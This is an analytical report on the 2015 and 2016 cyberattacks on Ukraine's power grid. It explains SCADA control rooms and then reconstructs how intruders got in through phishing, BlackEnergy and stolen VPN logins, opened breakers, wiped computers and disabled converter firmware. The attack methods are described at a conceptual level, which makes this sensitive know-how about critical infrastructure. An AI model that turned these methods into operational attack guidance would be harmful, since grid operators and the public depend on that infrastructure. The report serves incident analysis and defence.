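# The 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid and the risks of centralized remote control

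## How is a regional power grid run from a control room?

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by operating the remote-control systems of three regional power companies. On 17 December 2016, malware that could send switching commands by itself took a transmission substation out of service and blacked out part of Kyiv. The 2015 outages were the first publicly acknowledged to result from a cyberattack, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

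Both attacks worked by opening switches that utilities routinely open. To understand the attacks, a reader needs to know who owns those switches and how commands reach them.

### From power station to customer

Power stations generate electricity, transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, and distribution networks deliver it at lower voltage to homes and businesses. Lines meet at substations, where equipment changes the voltage and switches circuits. The switching is done by circuit breakers. Opening a breaker interrupts the circuit and cuts supply to everything downstream unless another path exists. In *CRASHOVERRIDE*, its 2017 study of the Kyiv malware, the security firm Dragos warns computer specialists that this use of "open" is the opposite of theirs, since an open firewall lets traffic through while an open breaker stops current.

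In Ukraine, different companies handle these stages. According to the OECD, production, transmission, distribution and supply became separate operations after the country set up a wholesale market in 1996. *Electricity law and regulation in Ukraine*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists the largest generators under that system as the nuclear company Energoatom, the hydropower company Ukrhydroenergo and five thermal companies. A state trader bought their output and resold it. Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, owned and ran the high-voltage network.

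Regional electricity distribution companies, called oblenergos, handled the last stage. Ukraine created them in 1995, one for each administrative region, according to the IEA's *Ukraine energy profile* (2020). Each was licensed to operate only in its own territory, as the energy group DTEK notes. A household near Ivano-Frankivsk, in western Ukraine, therefore got its electricity over the wires of one company, Prykarpattiaoblenergo, whose dispatchers did the switching.

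The two attacks hit different parts of this chain. The 2015 attack targeted oblenergos. Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around the capital, lost substations operating at 110 and 35 kilovolts. The 2016 attack targeted a single Ukrenergo transmission substation. A transmission substation feeds many smaller ones, so disabling one was enough to cut power to part of a city.

### The control room and its equipment

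A dispatcher is the control-room employee who monitors and switches the network. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) makes this possible from a distance by gathering measurements from remote equipment and carrying commands to it. In a distribution company, the dispatcher uses SCADA through a distribution management system (DMS), the software that shows the state of the network and accepts switching orders. The dispatcher sees all this on an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI). A remote terminal unit (RTU) in the substation reports measurements and passes commands to the equipment.

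A regional grid may be run from more than one control room. Distribution companies usually have a central office and branches, and E-ISAC points out that some branches do their own dispatching. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) reports that the intruders reached at least 17 local dispatch centres in 2015, with connections to more than 50 substations. The three companies also used three different DMSs, so details will have differed, though Dragos observes that the general process is much the same everywhere.

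### One order to open a breaker

Suppose that a crew has to repair a line and the dispatcher must first take it out of service.

The dispatcher logs in. *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning*, a utility procedure for putting a new breaker into service, requires a password that is valid for the particular action. Control software also commonly sorts users into roles, so that someone with a viewer's account can look at a breaker but not operate it. The dispatcher then clicks on the breaker's symbol. According to Ahmad's *Supervisory Control* (2026), the software should confirm, before the workstation sends anything, that engineers have marked the breaker as controllable, that nobody has blocked it for maintenance or testing, and that no other console is operating it. A small window then opens for the dispatcher to confirm the command.

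These checks protect well against accidental commands, but they are weak evidence of who is giving a command, because the software identifies users only by password and role. The 2015 intruders worked through the dispatchers' own operator screens, so they were already past all of these checks when they started.

The request travels from the workstation to the DMS server, which turns it into a message for the right substation. The server sends most switching commands in two stages, a procedure called select-before-operate. It first sends a message that selects one breaker, and the receiving device makes the selection and reports it back. The server sends the order to execute only after it receives this report, and the device carries out the order only if it arrives within a set time, as described in IECSA's *Data Acquisition and Control (DAC) Use Case*, a 2004 specification of how utilities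 exchange data with field equipment. While the selection lasts, no other user can operate that breaker.

Select-before-operate confirms that both ends of the link have the same breaker selected and that the command is recent. It doesn't check whether opening the breaker is a good idea or whether the person who sent the command had the right to. The step is also optional. Ahmad explains that engineers decide for each piece of equipment whether a command requires it or takes effect at once. The commissioning procedure is also based on the assumption that one operator will work through breakers one after another and never select several together. Dispatchers work this way, but a group of people at several workstations can go much faster.

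The message now crosses the communications link between the control room and the substation. Both ends must use the same protocol, a shared format for messages. Dragos notes that the usual protocols in Europe are IEC 104, which runs over ordinary data networks, and its older companion IEC 101, which runs over serial lines, the simple point-to-point cables used by older equipment. North American utilities mostly use DNP3 for the same purpose.

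In their basic form, the two IEC protocols give an RTU no way to establish who sent a message, so it accepts a well-formed command to open a breaker whichever computer sent it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which is responsible for both protocols, had published a method of authenticating commands before the attacks. Under IEC (2009), the receiver can answer a critical command with a challenge that only a holder of the right key can meet. The current version, IEC's *Telecontrol equipment and systems* (2025), lets the receiver verify that an authorized user sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. But these methods are extensions, which a utility has to adopt and the equipment at both ends has to support. After the first Ukrainian attack, E-ISAC was still recommending this kind of authentication as a defence against what intruders might try next.

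At the substation, the message may pass through a serial-to-Ethernet converter. Substation equipment stays in service for a long time, and many older devices have only a serial port, while the network that reaches them is modern. The converter repackages network traffic for the serial line and does the reverse for replies, without checking whether a command should be carried out. If the converter fails, operators in the control room can neither monitor nor operate the equipment behind it, even if the breaker itself still works.

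The RTU receives the command and turns it into an electrical signal. In the older arrangement that Ahmad describes, an output card in the RTU energizes one of its channels, which operates a small auxiliary relay, whose contacts in turn operate the high-voltage equipment. Some substations have another computer that confirms that the request is authorized before passing it on. There is usually also an interlock, a condition built into the wiring or software that must hold before the equipment will move. The interlock is the only check on the route that concerns the physical state of the substation. It is meant to prevent switching that would be unsafe at that moment. A healthy breaker is designed to be opened in normal service, so the interlock can allow a command that cuts off customers' power without harming the equipment.

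When the breaker opens, the line loses power and the RTU reports the change to the control room along the same route, usually within a second by IECSA's figures. The breaker's symbol on the operator's screen then changes. Many breakers signal their position with two binary digits instead of one. In the scheme Ahmad describes, 01 means on and 10 means off, while 00 and 11 match neither position and show the dispatcher that something is wrong. Engineers can also set a time limit for the reply, so that a breaker that fails to respond raises an alarm.

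The dispatcher sees only the last report that arrived from the breaker, and relies on every device along the way to have passed it on correctly. If the screen goes dark or the converter stops working, he can only use the telephone.

### Relays and crews

Breakers also open without an order from the control room. A protective relay detects a fault, such as the surge of current when a tree brings down a line, and trips a breaker automatically. It has to act quickly because a fault can wreck equipment long before a person reads the alarm. IECSA allows 1 to 4 milliseconds for messages between protective devices, compared with about a second for a routine report to the control room. The relay acts on its own measurements and keeps working when the SCADA system is down.

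That independence does not protect against a false command. When a breaker opens on an intruder's order, the line loses current, but there is no fault for the relay to detect. Protection and control are also less separate than they used to be. Modern relays are small computers on the substation's network, and EEPower's *Substation Components* describes them as handling both jobs and exposing their settings and controls to that network. In a newer substation, the RTU may pass the dispatcher's command to one of these relays, which then operates the breaker through its own output. The control room can also have protection settings changed remotely, for example ahead of a storm.

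The remaining method is manual operation, in which crews switch equipment at the substation. Dispatchers use it routinely for equipment that has no remote connection, and fall back on it when the electronics fail. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in its 2023 security guide that operators design systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which people do more, and from there to manual operation with no automation. Manual operation bypasses the password, the server, the link and the converter. It takes more time and people, because somebody has to drive to each site and stay in touch with the dispatcher while switching. The Ukrainian companies restored power this way in 2015.

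### Why utilities wanted remote control

When an ordinary fault occurs on a distribution line, a relay trips a breaker and several thousand customers may lose power. Without SCADA, the company finds out when customers telephone. A worker then drives to the substation and along the line, opens a switch on either side of the damage, and goes on to another switch to feed the healthy sections from a neighbouring line. With SCADA, the dispatcher sees within seconds which breaker tripped and can do much of the switching from the control room, so most customers have power again before the repair crew reaches the damage. On some networks, the switches do this rerouting automatically.

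Remote control also reduces staffing, because a company that can read and operate a substation from elsewhere does not need people there around the clock. It gives the dispatcher a view of the whole network, which no field crew can have. Before restoring a line, it helps to know how heavily loaded the neighbouring lines are, and before energizing anything, the dispatcher must know where crews are working. Under the commissioning procedure, the network operator's duties include the safety of the public and field crews.

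The result is centralized control, in which one control point or credential can operate equipment at many sites. This saves staff from travelling to each site, but it also lets an intruder reach many sites. How much this contributed to the Ukrainian outages is open to argument.

### How the office came to be connected

Centralized control can work without a connection to the rest of the company or to the internet. Early control systems were isolated, ran their manufacturers' own protocols and used specialized hardware. According to NIST, this changed because companies wanted to link these systems to their business systems and reach them remotely. Standard computers, operating systems and network protocols made both possible, and improvements in cost and performance encouraged the change.

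While running the grid, a SCADA system collects information that people outside the control room also need. IECSA lists planners who want the highs, lows and averages of past loads, maintenance staff who follow the health of equipment, and protection engineers who reconstruct disturbances. A data connection is the obvious way to give them this information, but each connection removes some of the isolation that had protected the older systems. The move to standard computers added further risk, because a control-room workstation that runs Windows is open to the same malware as any office machine. This includes wipers, which erase data so that the computer stops working. The intruders of 2015 used a wiper on the companies' machines.

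People outside the building also wanted access, such as engineers who needed to adjust a breaker's settings without driving to the substation and specialists on call at home at night. They usually connect through a virtual private network, or VPN, an encrypted connection that lets a remote user into an internal network. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the traffic, but it does not verify who is using the connection. Whitehead and colleagues also caution that a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. The Ukrainian companies' VPNs required only a user name and password.

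## How did the intruders reach the control systems in 2015?

An outsider with a stolen user name and password could enter the three companies' control networks as an employee. The intruders spent about nine months collecting these logins and learning how to use them. They first emailed office staff and took over computers on the office networks. Then they collected employees' logins and used the companies' own VPNs to reach the systems from which dispatchers ran the grid.

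### Emails with attachments

Somebody had already tried to get in on 12 May 2014, when staff at Prykarpattiaoblenergo received emails from forged addresses with malware in attached Word documents, according to *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), a reconstruction of the 2015 attack by the American consulting firm Booz Allen. Similar emails targeted all six of Ukraine's state railway operators the same day. Booz Allen does not know whether anyone was planning a blackout at that point and suggests the idea may have come later.

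In February 2015, some targets received emails that linked to a picture on an outside server but contained no malware, according to *BlackEnergy* (Cherepanov and Lipovsky, 2016). The picture had a different file name for each recipient, so if the recipient's email program loaded it, the sender learned who had opened the message. Cherepanov and Lipovsky, who work for the Slovak security firm ESET, think this was a trial to find out how many people would read the emails and open the attachments.

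From March, the emails carried malware. Whitehead and colleagues report that some looked like official correspondence from the Ukrainian energy ministry and had an Excel or Word file attached. Booz Allen found that the senders reused an Excel file they had used against television broadcasters earlier that month. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes a message sent that summer, during the war in the east of the country, with the subject line "Mobilization". The emails continued until January 2016, a month after the outages.

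The attachments contained macros, which are small programs embedded in Office documents to automate routine work. Office does not run macros in files like these until the user agrees, so the documents displayed a message encouraging readers to enable the content. When someone did, the macro installed a program called BlackEnergy 3 on the computer.

This step required no software exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a programming error. The macro did what Microsoft had designed macros to do, so a fully updated computer would also have run it. E-ISAC saw no exploit code in the incident and describes the use of existing functions as a theme of the operation.

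The group did have exploits. According to Cherepanov and Lipovsky, it used a PowerPoint flaw in August 2014 that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and its 2015 tools included one that used an old flaw in another company's driver to get malware past a Windows security check on servers. They do not say that anyone used this tool at the oblenergos. The finding that there was no exploit therefore covers only what investigators saw of this incident, not everything the group could do.

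### From one computer to the directory server

BlackEnergy appeared in 2007 as a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and its early versions circulated among criminals. By 2015 it was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer from a distance. Version 3 could run without administrator rights, which office workers usually lack.

The core program did little more than contact a server on the internet and fetch plug-ins for particular jobs. Cherepanov and Lipovsky collected 20 files of plug-ins from victims of the 2015 campaign, including energy companies, but five were empty. The plug-ins could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take screenshots, map the network and start programs on other machines. One also read the record of when a computer had been switched on and off, which the intruders could use to work out an employee's hours.

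Cherepanov and Lipovsky found nothing new for attacking SCADA systems. They had expected to, because the group had shown an interest in these systems before, and the US government had warned in October 2014 that the group was targeting operator-screen software from three manufacturers. Most of the plug-ins apparently dated from 2013 and 2014, and the two researchers suggest that the intruders already had everything they needed.

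The intruders avoided depending on a single infection. In April 2015 they installed additional backdoors on computers they had already compromised, according to Whitehead and colleagues. The ESET researchers also saw networks where each infected computer contacted a different outside server, so a company that found one infection and blocked its server could easily miss the others. Ukraine's deputy energy minister later said the intruders had been collecting information for at least six months before the attack.

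The intruders' main target on the office network was the directory server, or domain controller. In a company that uses Windows, this server keeps the list of users and checks their passwords when they log in. Someone with administrator rights on it can create new users and decide what they may do. At Prykarpattiaoblenergo, the intruders compromised a domain controller and may then have cracked the passwords stored there. At Kyivoblenergo, they intercepted passwords by a method that Whitehead and colleagues call unknown. Booz Allen cites reports that the VPN logins also came from domain controllers.

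It is unclear whether BlackEnergy stole any of these passwords. Whitehead and colleagues write that there was no sign of its password-stealing plug-in on the compromised networks, while Cherepanov and Lipovsky of ESET list that plug-in among those used in 2015. Both accounts may be right, because Cherepanov and Lipovsky do not say which victim each plug-in came from.

Once the intruders had working passwords, they no longer needed the malware. E-ISAC thinks they probably soon stopped relying on the infected computers and logged in as authorized users instead, which made them harder to notice. Even if a company had removed every copy of BlackEnergy, the intruders could still have had access to its network.

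### Into the control network

Booz Allen reports that the companies had put firewalls between their internal networks and separated the control systems from the rest. But the VPN allowed access across that boundary, and the intruders now had valid logins for it. Whitehead and colleagues add that the firewall rules were badly configured. E-ISAC notes that the firewall also allowed the intruders to use remote administration software already on the systems.

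The intruders prepared two ways of operating the grid. They could use the remote support software that the company had installed on a dispatcher's workstation to take over that machine. They could also run the DMS client on a computer elsewhere and send commands over the VPN to the company's DMS server.

Either way, the intruders had to learn to use three different DMSs. They could do some of this in advance, since E-ISAC found that an online search was enough to identify the three DMS vendors and that manufacturers had posted details of the companies' remote terminal units on the internet. But each company sets up its system differently, so a manual would not have shown the intruders which on-screen symbol stood for which breaker. Booz Allen doubts that they scanned the control networks automatically, because a scan can interrupt communications with the equipment. It thinks they learned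 the existing screens and controls, which would have left few traces. E-ISAC found no exploits against the DMS products.

The intruders also wrote malicious firmware (a device's built-in software) for the substations' serial-to-Ethernet converters. E-ISAC is highly confident that they tested their methods before the attack, probably on their own equipment. It considers their greatest strength to be their patient reconnaissance and the coordination it made possible, rather than any of their tools.

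### The dispute over BlackEnergy

Early reports often blamed the outages on malware, as in Trend Micro's *First Malware-Driven Power Outage Reported in Ukraine*. The suspicion was reasonable at the time, since ESET had found similar malware at two or more utilities besides Prykarpattiaoblenergo, as Fortune (2016) reported on 5 January.

The security training institute SANS soon rejected this explanation. *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, which SANS published in January 2016, points out that a distribution network keeps supplying power when its SCADA system fails. Malware that erases the control room's computers prevents dispatchers from monitoring the network, but the breakers stay closed until something opens them. SANS also warned that many of the malware samples then in circulation might have come from other parts of the same campaign and been unrelated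 to the outages.

SANS staff then wrote the March study with E-ISAC. According to the study, the intruders used BlackEnergy 3 to enter the office networks and begin collecting passwords. It says that neither BlackEnergy 3 nor the KillDisk wiper could cause an outage by itself, and that the intruders opened the breakers themselves through the control systems. Cherepanov and Lipovsky agree that BlackEnergy probably did not cause the outage directly, but say that the intruders "definitely" used it to prepare the attack.

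ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, was more cautious. Its public alert in February, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, stated that each of the three companies had reported a BlackEnergy infection but that the malware's role was unknown. A fuller version with restricted circulation, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), followed on 7 March. It states that ICS-CERT lacks the evidence to confirm that BlackEnergy played any role, and that any remote access trojan could have done the same job. It describes a connection between the phishing emails and the outages as probable in one place and unclear in another.

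These positions differ partly because the investigators had different evidence. ICS-CERT was part of a US team that travelled to Ukraine and interviewed managers, operations staff and IT staff at six organizations. The team did not independently review technical evidence, but it found that the interviews and the documents it saw supported one another. The interviews are good evidence of what the staff saw happen in the control rooms in December, but much weaker evidence of how somebody stole a password months earlier, because none of the staff noticed the theft.

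SANS staff had seen some of the technical data, including material the energy companies had not made public. ESET had malware from the companies' computers. Its researchers also knew of a case in which the log of Radmin, a remote support program, recorded connections to an operator's computer at the time of the outage. The log is good evidence of how the intruders operated the breakers, but it does not show where they got their access.

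The foothold theory is the most likely one because BlackEnergy was on the networks of all three companies, could steal passwords, and arrived early enough to do so. But no published record links a particular infection to a particular stolen password, and the infections alone prove little, because the same campaign reached many Ukrainian organizations that had no outage. The published evidence therefore doesn't justify the word "definitely".

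Later reconstructions add little independent support. Whitehead and colleagues relied on ICS-CERT, E-ISAC and the Ukrainian government as well as their own research. Booz Allen analysed malware samples itself but took much of the rest from public reports. It filled some gaps by assuming that the intruders had used the same methods as in their October 2015 attack on Ukrainian broadcasters.

In an appendix, E-ISAC rated the credibility of the claim that cyberattacks caused the outages five out of five, and the technical information available four out of five. Recordings of network traffic during the attack and logs from the field equipment were missing.

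### Missed chances to detect the intruders

An attack on several television companies on 24 and 25 October 2015, in which intruders destroyed video data and disabled computers, could have warned the electricity distributors. Booz Allen reports that investigators found the same BlackEnergy and KillDisk samples there as in the attacks on the distributors. Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented the case in November. If the distributors had searched their own networks for the same malware, they might have found the infections several weeks before they lost control of their substations.

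The intruders also created user accounts. According to ICS-CERT, this was the first thing they did at one company, where they gave the new accounts special privileges on the network. ICS-CERT believes that monitoring for such changes would have alerted administrators weeks before the attack. This is plausible, since a company should know who its administrators are, but someone would still have had to read and investigate the alert.

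Network monitoring could also have revealed the intruders' reconnaissance and several VPN connections at unusual times, Robert Lee of SANS, who worked on the E-ISAC study, told Dark Reading in *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*. Unusual activity is easier to spot on a control network than on an office network because the same machines exchange the same kinds of messages every day.

Booz Allen describes extensive logging on the companies' systems and firewalls, which helped investigators afterwards. The companies apparently had no one watching the control network continuously, although E-ISAC bases this on media reports.

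ICS-CERT found that only one of the six organizations was following its recommended practices for monitoring control networks, and that this organization had no outage. Six cases are far too few to show that the monitoring prevented one. Three of the six had no outage, so even if monitoring made no difference, the monitored organization had a one-in-two chance of being among them. The other two avoided outages without following the recommendations. ICS-CERT does not say that the monitored organization detected and removed the intruders. It may have been better protected in other ways, or the intruders may never have planned to disrupt it.

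The sources also disagree about what kind of organizations these were. Whitehead and colleagues, of the equipment manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, write that the intruders got into six oblenergos, three of which lost power. ICS-CERT describes three oblenergos and three other organizations, some from other sectors. Sobczak and Behr mention at least three other energy companies.

ICS-CERT's account is the most reliable, because its team conducted the interviews and Whitehead and colleagues cite ICS-CERT for their statement about the other three organizations. If that account is correct, at least some of the organizations without an outage had no electricity customers, and the one that monitored its network may have been one of them.

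## What happened on 23 December 2015?

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, the intruders logged in to the control systems of three oblenergos and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also erased computers, ruined substation equipment, cut the power to servers and tied up telephone lines so that staff would take longer to restore supply.

### Timeline

ICS-CERT found that in several cases one of the intruders' first actions was to schedule the shutdown of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a unit with batteries that keeps servers running when the mains fails. The servers draw their electricity through the UPS, so switching off its output shuts them down even if the mains is working. Staff can manage many of these units over the network, and the intruders were able to do the same. At one company, they scheduled the shutdown 30 minutes before operating any breakers, and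 timed it to cut power to the main data centre several hours later. The company was probably Kyivoblenergo, where Whitehead and colleagues report a similar UPS shutdown for the servers.

| Local time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 3:00 p.m. | The intruders scheduled the data centre's power shutdown | ICS-CERT |
| 3:30 p.m. | They opened the first breaker | Whitehead and colleagues |
| 3:31 p.m. | They began on a second company | Whitehead and colleagues |
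| About 4:00 p.m. | They began on the third company | Whitehead and colleagues |
| 4:10 p.m. | Staff at one company disabled an administrator account, and the intruders carried on with another | Whitehead and colleagues |
| Near the end of the attack | The intruders overwrote converter firmware and ran the KillDisk wiper | ICS-CERT |
| About 4:30 p.m. | The attack on the breakers ended | Whitehead and colleagues |
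| 6:00 p.m. | A control centre lost its backup power | Sobczak and Behr |
| About 9:30 p.m. | The last customers had power again | Whitehead and colleagues |

The times given for the 3:00, 4:30 and 9:30 p.m. entries are approximate because they are calculated from durations in the sources. The 6 p.m. event may be the shutdown that the intruders had scheduled three hours earlier, but Sobczak and Behr do not name the company.

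Prykarpattiaoblenergo was the first to lose power, since Sobczak and Behr place the 3:30 p.m. outage in and around Ivano-Frankivsk. Kyivoblenergo was probably second, because its outage began at about 3:35 p.m., according to E-ISAC, a few minutes after the attack on the second company started. That leaves Chernivtsioblenergo, in western Ukraine, as the third. According to ICS-CERT's public alert, company staff told US investigators that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other, and the clock times are consistent with this.

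### Two ways of opening the breakers

The intruders opened most of the breakers by taking over dispatchers' workstations. According to ICS-CERT, they connected with the companies' own remote support tools. The dispatchers' keyboards and mice stopped working, but their screens stayed on. They could see the cursor moving across the network diagram and the breakers opening, but could not stop it from their workstations.

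Some operators recorded a video and shared it with ICS-CERT. Whitehead and colleagues write that the cursor moved as if a person were using the mouse, and that there is no evidence of an automated attack. They conclude that parts of the operation required a team, because the intruders worked through at least 17 local dispatch centres in a very short time. ICS-CERT also describes several people operating the breakers from outside.

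The intruders opened the remaining breakers from a computer elsewhere instead of a dispatcher's workstation. They ran the DMS client on that computer and sent commands over the VPN straight to the company's DMS server. ICS-CERT does not say how many breakers they opened this way.

The software accepted commands from both places because the commands passed all its checks. Those sent from a hijacked workstation came from the usual machine, under an account with the required permissions, so the DMS server had no way to distinguish an attacker from an operator.

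With the remote client, the order came from an unfamiliar computer, but the server accepted this order too. The intruders had a valid VPN login, and their client was, in ICS-CERT's words, "properly configured", so its requests were in the format the server required. The server then produced an ordinary switching message, which the substation equipment carried out.

The login pattern was unusual, since several users connected at about the same time from unfamiliar internet addresses. Sobczak and Behr point out that nobody had programmed the systems to flag this. An address check at the DMS server might have caught the remote client. It would have been less useful against an intruder on a hijacked workstation, because the server would have received only the workstation's own address. The company would have had to catch that intruder earlier, at the VPN or when the remote access tool started.

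When an attacker takes over a dispatcher's workstation, the moving cursor is an obvious sign that somebody else is in control. When a command comes from a client elsewhere, the dispatcher sees only the breaker's symbol change, as it would after a fault or an order from a colleague. Disconnecting the hijacked workstation would stop an attacker who is controlling it but would not affect a client that communicates directly with the server.

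### How the intruders tried to delay recovery

A dispatcher can close an undamaged breaker from the control room as easily as open it. This requires a working login, a computer, electricity for that computer and its server, and a link to the substation. A telephone also helps. The intruders attacked all of these. ICS-CERT judged that they took the destructive steps to interfere with the expected efforts to restore power.

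In several cases the intruders changed the passwords of important systems. Staff who regained control of their computers, or moved to other ones, could no longer log in. This was the easiest of the intruders' actions to reverse, because an administrator can normally reset a password. But that takes time, and it requires an administrator account whose password the intruders haven't also changed.

The intruders replaced the firmware of serial-to-Ethernet converters at substations with a version that did not work. According to ICS-CERT, they did the same to some network routers. Without a working converter, even a dispatcher with a working computer and a valid password could not close a substation's breakers remotely, so someone had to go there to close them.

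Neither the companies' staff nor the manufacturers could repair the converters, so the companies had to replace them. ICS-CERT does not know exactly how the intruders installed the firmware, but both affected models allowed authorized users to update them remotely, so stolen passwords may have been enough here too. E-ISAC found that the firmware was consistent across devices and that the intruders uploaded it to several sites within a short time. The number of converters they destroyed is unknown.

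E-ISAC calls destroying the converters "blowing the bridges". The intruders' own commands passed through the converters, so they had to open the breakers at a substation before destroying its converter. Afterwards, they could no longer operate that substation either.

All three companies told ICS-CERT that the intruders ran KillDisk at the end of the attack. The program erased selected files and damaged the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer needs to start normally. It ran on servers and on computers used by managers, grid operators, and personnel and finance staff, but not on every computer. E-ISAC notes that on some machines it only deleted logs, which removed evidence of what the intruders had done but did not stop dispatchers from working.

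The dispatchers lost their view of the network when KillDisk erased control-room computers. At one or more substations, it also erased an RTU's Windows card, which ran a local operator screen. Whitehead and colleagues report that the manufacturer could not restore that unit.

According to Booz Allen, the intruders probably spread KillDisk to so many machines by putting it in a shared network folder and using the domain controller to make the machines fetch it and run it when they restarted. This is partly an inference from the attack on Ukrainian broadcasters two months earlier, in which investigators had seen the same technique, but it agrees with ICS-CERT's finding that KillDisk took full effect after a reboot. If so, the scheduled power cuts had a second purpose, which was to trigger KillDisk by forcing servers to restart. An employee who restarted a misbehaving computer could also have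 triggered it.

The shutdowns of backup power supplies (UPSs) affected different equipment at different companies. At Prykarpattiaoblenergo, the intruders shut down the UPS for the internal telephone exchange, according to Whitehead and colleagues. ICS-CERT describes an attack on an internal telephone server, evidently the same one, that cut a company's communications with its regional offices and substations. Losing the phones mattered more than usual because the dispatchers' screens were useless, so dispatchers had to direct crews by voice, and crews needed to report which breakers they had closed.

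At Kyivoblenergo, the attackers targeted the computer servers. If the 6 p.m. power cut that Sobczak and Behr describe happened there, it stopped the control system from rebooting and left staff unable to see the state of the network. Kyivoblenergo's outage started at about 3:35 p.m. and lasted three hours, so the servers would have gone down about half an hour before the company restored supply.

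**Telephone calls.** Automated systems placed thousands of calls to call centres, so that real customers could not get through. ICS-CERT heard about these calls at one company, while Whitehead and colleagues report them at both Prykarpattiaoblenergo and Kyivoblenergo. They note that Kyivoblenergo recorded the problem as a technical failure in its call centre, which may be why ICS-CERT counted only one company. Prykarpattiaoblenergo asked its customers not to call about outages while it worked out what was happening.

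Investigators disagree about the purpose of the calls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* describes them as a way to prevent customers from reporting the outage. E-ISAC first thought so too, but came to believe that the intruders more likely wanted to frustrate customers by leaving them without help or information. Either way, the calls deprived the companies of information. Kyivoblenergo later said publicly that it responded more slowly because it had no working operator screens and could not take calls about where the power was out. ICS-CERT adds that the calls disrupted coordination inside the company.

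The converter damage was probably the most effective of these acts. Staff could reset a password or find another computer, but they could not restore the link to a substation from the control room if its converter no longer worked. The damage's effect on the length of the outage is harder to judge because the companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand instead of waiting for the links to be restored.

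### How many customers lost power?

The lowest figure, 80,000 customers, came from Kyivoblenergo's notice to its own customers. E-ISAC explains that people took it for the total until they learned that three companies had lost power. News reports were confused for some time about how many companies were affected. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainian power companies attacked by hackers*, published about a week after the attack, an ESET researcher still describes Prykarpattiaoblenergo as the only Ukrainian electricity company to have reported an outage.

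ICS-CERT obtained the figure of 225,000, the total for all three companies, by interviewing them. It is the best available number, but it is not exact. ICS-CERT writes both "approximately" and "over" 225,000 in the same document, and E-ISAC writes "up to" in one place.

Other accounts give 230,000. This could be the same total rounded, but some of them count people instead of customers. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, refers to more than 230,000 "residents". An electricity customer is usually a household or a business, so 225,000 customers would mean several hundred thousand people. The 230,000 figure is therefore not a reliable count of the people who lost power.

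According to The Conversation's *Cyberattack on Ukraine grid*, the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN first reported a much larger outage, with about half the homes in the Ivano-Frankivsk region losing power. The region has 1.4 million people, so that would be about 700,000. If Kyivoblenergo accounted for 80,000 of the 225,000 customers, the other two companies accounted for about 145,000, or 435,000 people across two regions at three people per customer. TSN's estimate, published only a day after the attack, was probably too high.

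### How many substations, and whose?

E-ISAC writes that at least 27 substations went offline across the three companies. It took this number from press coverage and believed, with medium confidence, that it was too low. The same study reports that Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30 substations, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts, which also suggests that 27 is too low.

ICS-CERT's figure of over 50 counts the substations where intruders operated breakers, which did not necessarily lose all supply. A substation has several breakers, and opening one may cut off a single line while the others stay live. The figures of 30 for Kyivoblenergo and over 50 for all three companies are therefore compatible, and 27 is best treated as an early undercount.

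Some accounts assign the same 30 substations, with the same split between voltages, to Prykarpattiaoblenergo, along with about 230,000 people. E-ISAC's version, which assigns them to Kyivoblenergo, is more convincing because it also gives a starting time, a duration of three hours and a figure of 80,000 customers, which it traces to Kyivoblenergo's own notice. Assigning 230,000 customers to Prykarpattiaoblenergo would also leave none of the total for the other two companies. The mix-up is understandable because most early reports named Prykarpattiaoblenergo.

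### How long did it last, and how much electricity was lost?

Published estimates of the outage's length range from one to six hours. They differ mainly because crews restored substations one at a time, so customers of the same company could get their power back hours apart. Kyivoblenergo reported that its substations were out for three hours. Whitehead and colleagues give six hours as the maximum, while Sobczak and Behr write that the outage lasted less than six hours "in most places", so a few places may have waited longer.

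Mild weather limited the harm. Kyiv averages about −2°C in December, but temperatures that day rose above 10°C in much of the country. Sobczak and Behr add that hospitals and important government buildings routinely kept backup generators.

Ukraine's energy ministry said in a statement of 12 February 2016 that up to 73 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity had not been supplied, or 0.015% of the country's daily consumption. This implies that Ukraine used about 487,000 MWh a day, an average of roughly 20,000 megawatts (MW). The ministry's percentage makes the event look very small, partly because it compares a few hours in three regions with a full day in the whole country. Whitehead and colleagues report that the companies lost over 130 MW of load, the power that customers were drawing. That is about 0.6% of average national demand, about 40 times the ministry's percentage.

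E-ISAC also rates the outages' impact on the national power system as low, because they were short and affected a very small share of Ukraine's customers. It says the three companies probably rated the impact as high or critical.

The ministry's figure and the 130 MW do not fit together well. Energy is power multiplied by time, so dividing one by the other shows how long the full loss could have lasted:

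73 MWh ÷ 130 MW ≈ 0.56 hours, or about 34 minutes.

The ministry reported "up to" 73 MWh of energy not supplied, and Whitehead and colleagues reported "over" 130 MW of lost load. Together, these figures imply an average outage of at most 34 minutes, but the shortest outage in the published range is one hour. If every customer had lost power for one hour, the energy not supplied would have been at least 130 MWh, rising to at least 780 MWh for six hours.

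Gradual restoration explains only part of the gap. Suppose Kyivoblenergo lost about 46 MW of load, in proportion to its share of the customers, and restored it at a steady rate over three hours. The company would then have failed to supply about 69 MWh, which is nearly the ministry's total even before counting the two other companies.

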